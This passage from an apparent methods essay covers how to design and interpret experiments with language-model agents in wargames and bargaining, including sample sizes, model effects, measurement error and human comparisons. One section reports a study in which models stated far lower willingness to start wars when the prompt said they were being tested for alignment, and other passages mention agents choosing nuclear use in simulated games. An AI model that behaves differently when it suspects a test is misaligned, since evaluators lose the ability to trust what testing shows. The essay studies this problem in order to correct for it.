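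*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the new protocol cuts nuclear use to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.24) / 0.35² ≈ 18.4, so each condition needs about 19 runs. If the new rate is 80%, it gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.15² ≈ 72.4, or about 73 runs. The approximation underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, and a common correction raises the two figures to 27 and 88.

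Most of the wargames fall short of this. Rivera and colleagues ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, and Elbaum and Panter ran each treatment ten times. With ten runs per condition, the formula gives a 54% chance of detecting the fall to 60% and an 18% chance of detecting the fall to 80%. Such a study can still detect a very large effect, but a finding of no difference is very weak evidence that the rules don't matter.

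In Payne's tournament, nuclear use occurred in eight of the nine open-ended games and in all twelve with a deadline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repeating all 21 games with one new rule, such as a binding ceasefire, would provide just enough data to detect a fall in nuclear use from 95% of games to 60%, by the simple sample-size formula, but would probably miss a fall to 80%.

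League and Dawson complain that most wargames described as analytic have too few control runs and do not adequately quantify statistical significance. Their own game has the same weakness. They propose a few hundred runs for their four combinations, which would be about right for one model, since 73 runs per combination makes 292.

Showing that a protocol works better on one model than on another takes more runs than showing that it works on one model. If a rule cuts nuclear use from 95% to 60% with model A but only from 95% to 80% with model B, detecting the difference between those effects requires about 98 runs in each of the four cells (each model with and without the rule). With only 19 runs per cell, an experimenter could detect the effect on model A, get a non-significant result for model B, and wrongly conclude that the rule does nothing there.

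Counting moves instead of games makes a sample look larger than it is. The Greenland game produced 108,120 recorded actions from 3,604 games of 30 actions each. Actions in the same game influence one another. If their correlation were 0.2, the 30 actions would carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 4.4 independent ones. The number of models also matters, because a million runs with two models would give precise results for those two but wouldn't help predict how a third would behave.

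### Five models under one protocol

The best evidence on the size of the model effect in bargaining comes from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which held the protocol fixed while five models haggled over second-hand and retail goods. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds.

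In 400 of the listings, the buyer's secret maximum was at least as high as the seller's secret minimum, so a deal could benefit both. The buyer's share of the possible gain ranged from 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from OpenAI's o3, to 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3.

That 50-point spread comes from changing both agents at once. When only the buyer's model changed, the buyer's average share across all opponents ranged from 24.3% to 47.2%, and when only the seller's model changed, the seller's average share ranged from 49.6% to 77.0%. Changing the buyer's model had less effect on whether the agents reached a deal, with average deal rates from 86.4% to 98.0%. The toughest bargainer, o3, had the highest deal rate in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then conceded quickly.

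Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters as much as the choice of role. The effect of role also depends on the model. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with a copy of itself, the seller took 51.5% of the gain, but when o3 did so, the seller took 67.7%. Part of the seller's advantage may come from the turn order, because the seller names the first price. Letting the buyer open in half of the negotiations would separate the effect of going first from the effect of being the seller.

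In the other 200 listings, no price could suit both sides, so any deal cost somebody money. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a losing deal in 11.5% of these cases, while o3 sellers never did. Software that blocked offers below the seller's minimum would have prevented all of the GPT-4.1 sellers' losses, so a strong model effect under one protocol can disappear under another.

The model effect looks much smaller when measured as a percentage of price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable. The figures may still be close, because if an item sells for about $100 and the two sides' limits are $10 apart, an extra $2 is 20% of the available gain. Neither study measured escalation, and the models in the Yale tournament date from 2025.

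### Errors that look like a protocol effect

Measurement errors distort a comparison of protocols most when they are more common under one protocol than another. Software that detects agreements can cause this problem, as Albayaydh and Zhao found when they corrected their count for free dialogue. The Yale agents avoided it by making and accepting offers through separate commands. That isn't possible when free talk is one of the conditions, so people should then read a random sample of transcripts from every condition.

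Discarding failed runs can also distort the result. Suppose an agent refuses to play in 20 runs out of 100, and 40 of the remaining 80 turn violent. The rate of violence is 40% if the experimenter counts refusals as peaceful and 50% if the experimenter discards them. A protocol that provokes more refusals could look more dangerous for that reason alone.

Many researchers use another language model to score the outcome. In *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026), six models acted out a political crisis in English or Turkish, and GPT-4o graded what they wrote. GPT-4o was instructed to apply the same standard in both languages, but it may not have done so. A judge model could also mistake the polite wording of a mediated session for real de-escalation.

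Even errors that are equally common in every condition increase the number of runs needed. Suppose a judge classifies runs correctly 81% of the time, which was GPT-4.1's accuracy when it labelled messages in the jersey dispute. A true fall from 95% to 60% then appears as a fall from about 78% to 56%, and the experimenter needs 70 runs per condition instead of 19 to detect it. Where possible, the software should record actions directly, such as whether an agent launched a missile.

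A company can also update a model partway through an experiment. If a researcher runs all the free-talk games in March and all the mediated ones in April, an update between them would look like an effect of mediation. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, guarded against this by shuffling the order of all requests and recording the model version, provider and time of each one.

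Chupilkin studied whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war in each of 32 scenarios, from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it, and it fell for all 20 models. The smallest fall was 5.4 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

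The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models responded less to the chance of winning and to public support. The evidence that they gave civilian deaths more weight was uncertain.

A prompt that introduces a neutral mediator may look more like a safety test than one that describes two armies at a border. Mediation would then appear to reduce escalation because it made agents suspect a test. If agents suspected a test equally under every protocol, the bias in their average answers might cancel out. Even then, an agent that already answers zero cannot go lower under a better protocol, and one that has stopped responding to its chance of winning will not react to a rule that lowers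 that chance. Chupilkin measured stated willingness in single answers, after an unusually direct hint, so the size of the problem in a long negotiation is unknown. An experimenter could estimate it by adding the same hint to half of the runs under each protocol.

If only the freeform condition needs a language model to adjudicate moves, any difference between it and the fixed-menu condition may come from escalation by the adjudicator. One check would be to give several adjudicators the same moves from finished games and compare their descriptions of the damage. If those descriptions differ more than the results under the two protocols do, the experiment cannot separate the adjudicator's effect from the protocol's.

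### What a wargame with language models can justify

Matlin and Riedl object to using results from open-ended wargames in real planning, no matter how many times the games are run. In these games, a language model may be both player and adjudicator. They argue that no wargame involving language models should inform military planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for that use. They do not think ordinary benchmarks can supply that evidence. For now, they would use open-ended wargames only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

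One game in which an agent launches a nuclear weapon without good reason proves that this can happen, but a hundred games without a launch prove much less. An agent that launches in 3% of games would still have about a 5% chance of playing a hundred games without a launch. That makes 3% a rough upper limit on the launch rate, but only in the scenario tested, and a real crisis will differ from it.

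A comparison of protocols supports a more modest claim than a safety case does. It can show, for example, that a binding ceasefire halved the number of attacks by certain models in a certain game. That would be a good reason to test the ceasefire elsewhere, but a peaceful ending in that game would be weak grounds for letting those models advise a government.

### A fair comparison with people

To find out whether protocols affect AI agents as strongly as people, researchers need a second crossed design, with people and LLM agents as the rows. The quantity of interest is the difference between two protocol effects:

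(agents with mediation − agents without) − (people with mediation − people without)

A comparison between people and LLM agents is fair only if both groups do the same task, undergo the same change of protocol, and are measured in the same way. If people settle a real lawsuit with a professional mediator while LLM agents haggle over a jersey with a chatbot as mediator, any difference in results could come from the dispute, the mediator or the kind of negotiator. The results would be even harder to compare if escalation were measured by court cases in one group and by angry words in the other.

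Several studies meet two of the three conditions. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people and several language models play the same trading game under identical conditions. The two groups achieved similar total gains but traded differently. *PieArena* (2026) compares 167 negotiation sessions at a business school with more than 25,000 between language models. Neither study tested what happens when a mediator joins, so both compare negotiators rather than measure the effect of a process.

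*LLM Rationalis?* comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It compared people with four models, in both ordinary-language bargaining and exchanges of numerical offers, and measured how each side conceded. People adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models opened with extreme positions and pursued fixed targets regardless of their bargaining power. The study compares formats but does not cover mediation or escalation. No published study appears to meet all three conditions for mediation.

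Casella and colleagues recorded how often people kept the peace with and without a computer mediator. Running their game with LLM agents would allow a comparison between agents and people under both protocols, provided the payoffs, the mediator and the definition of peace stayed the same. The human participants played many rounds and could learn from them, so the agents would need a record of their own earlier rounds.

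The analysis should compare the changes in percentage points. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that LLM agents produced less varied outcomes than people in a cooperation game. Dividing each group's effect by its standard deviation, as researchers often do, would therefore exaggerate the agents' response relative to people's. If mediation raised both groups' scores by 10 points, and the standard deviation was 10 among agents and 20 among people, the standardised effect would be 1.0 for the agents and 0.5 for the people.
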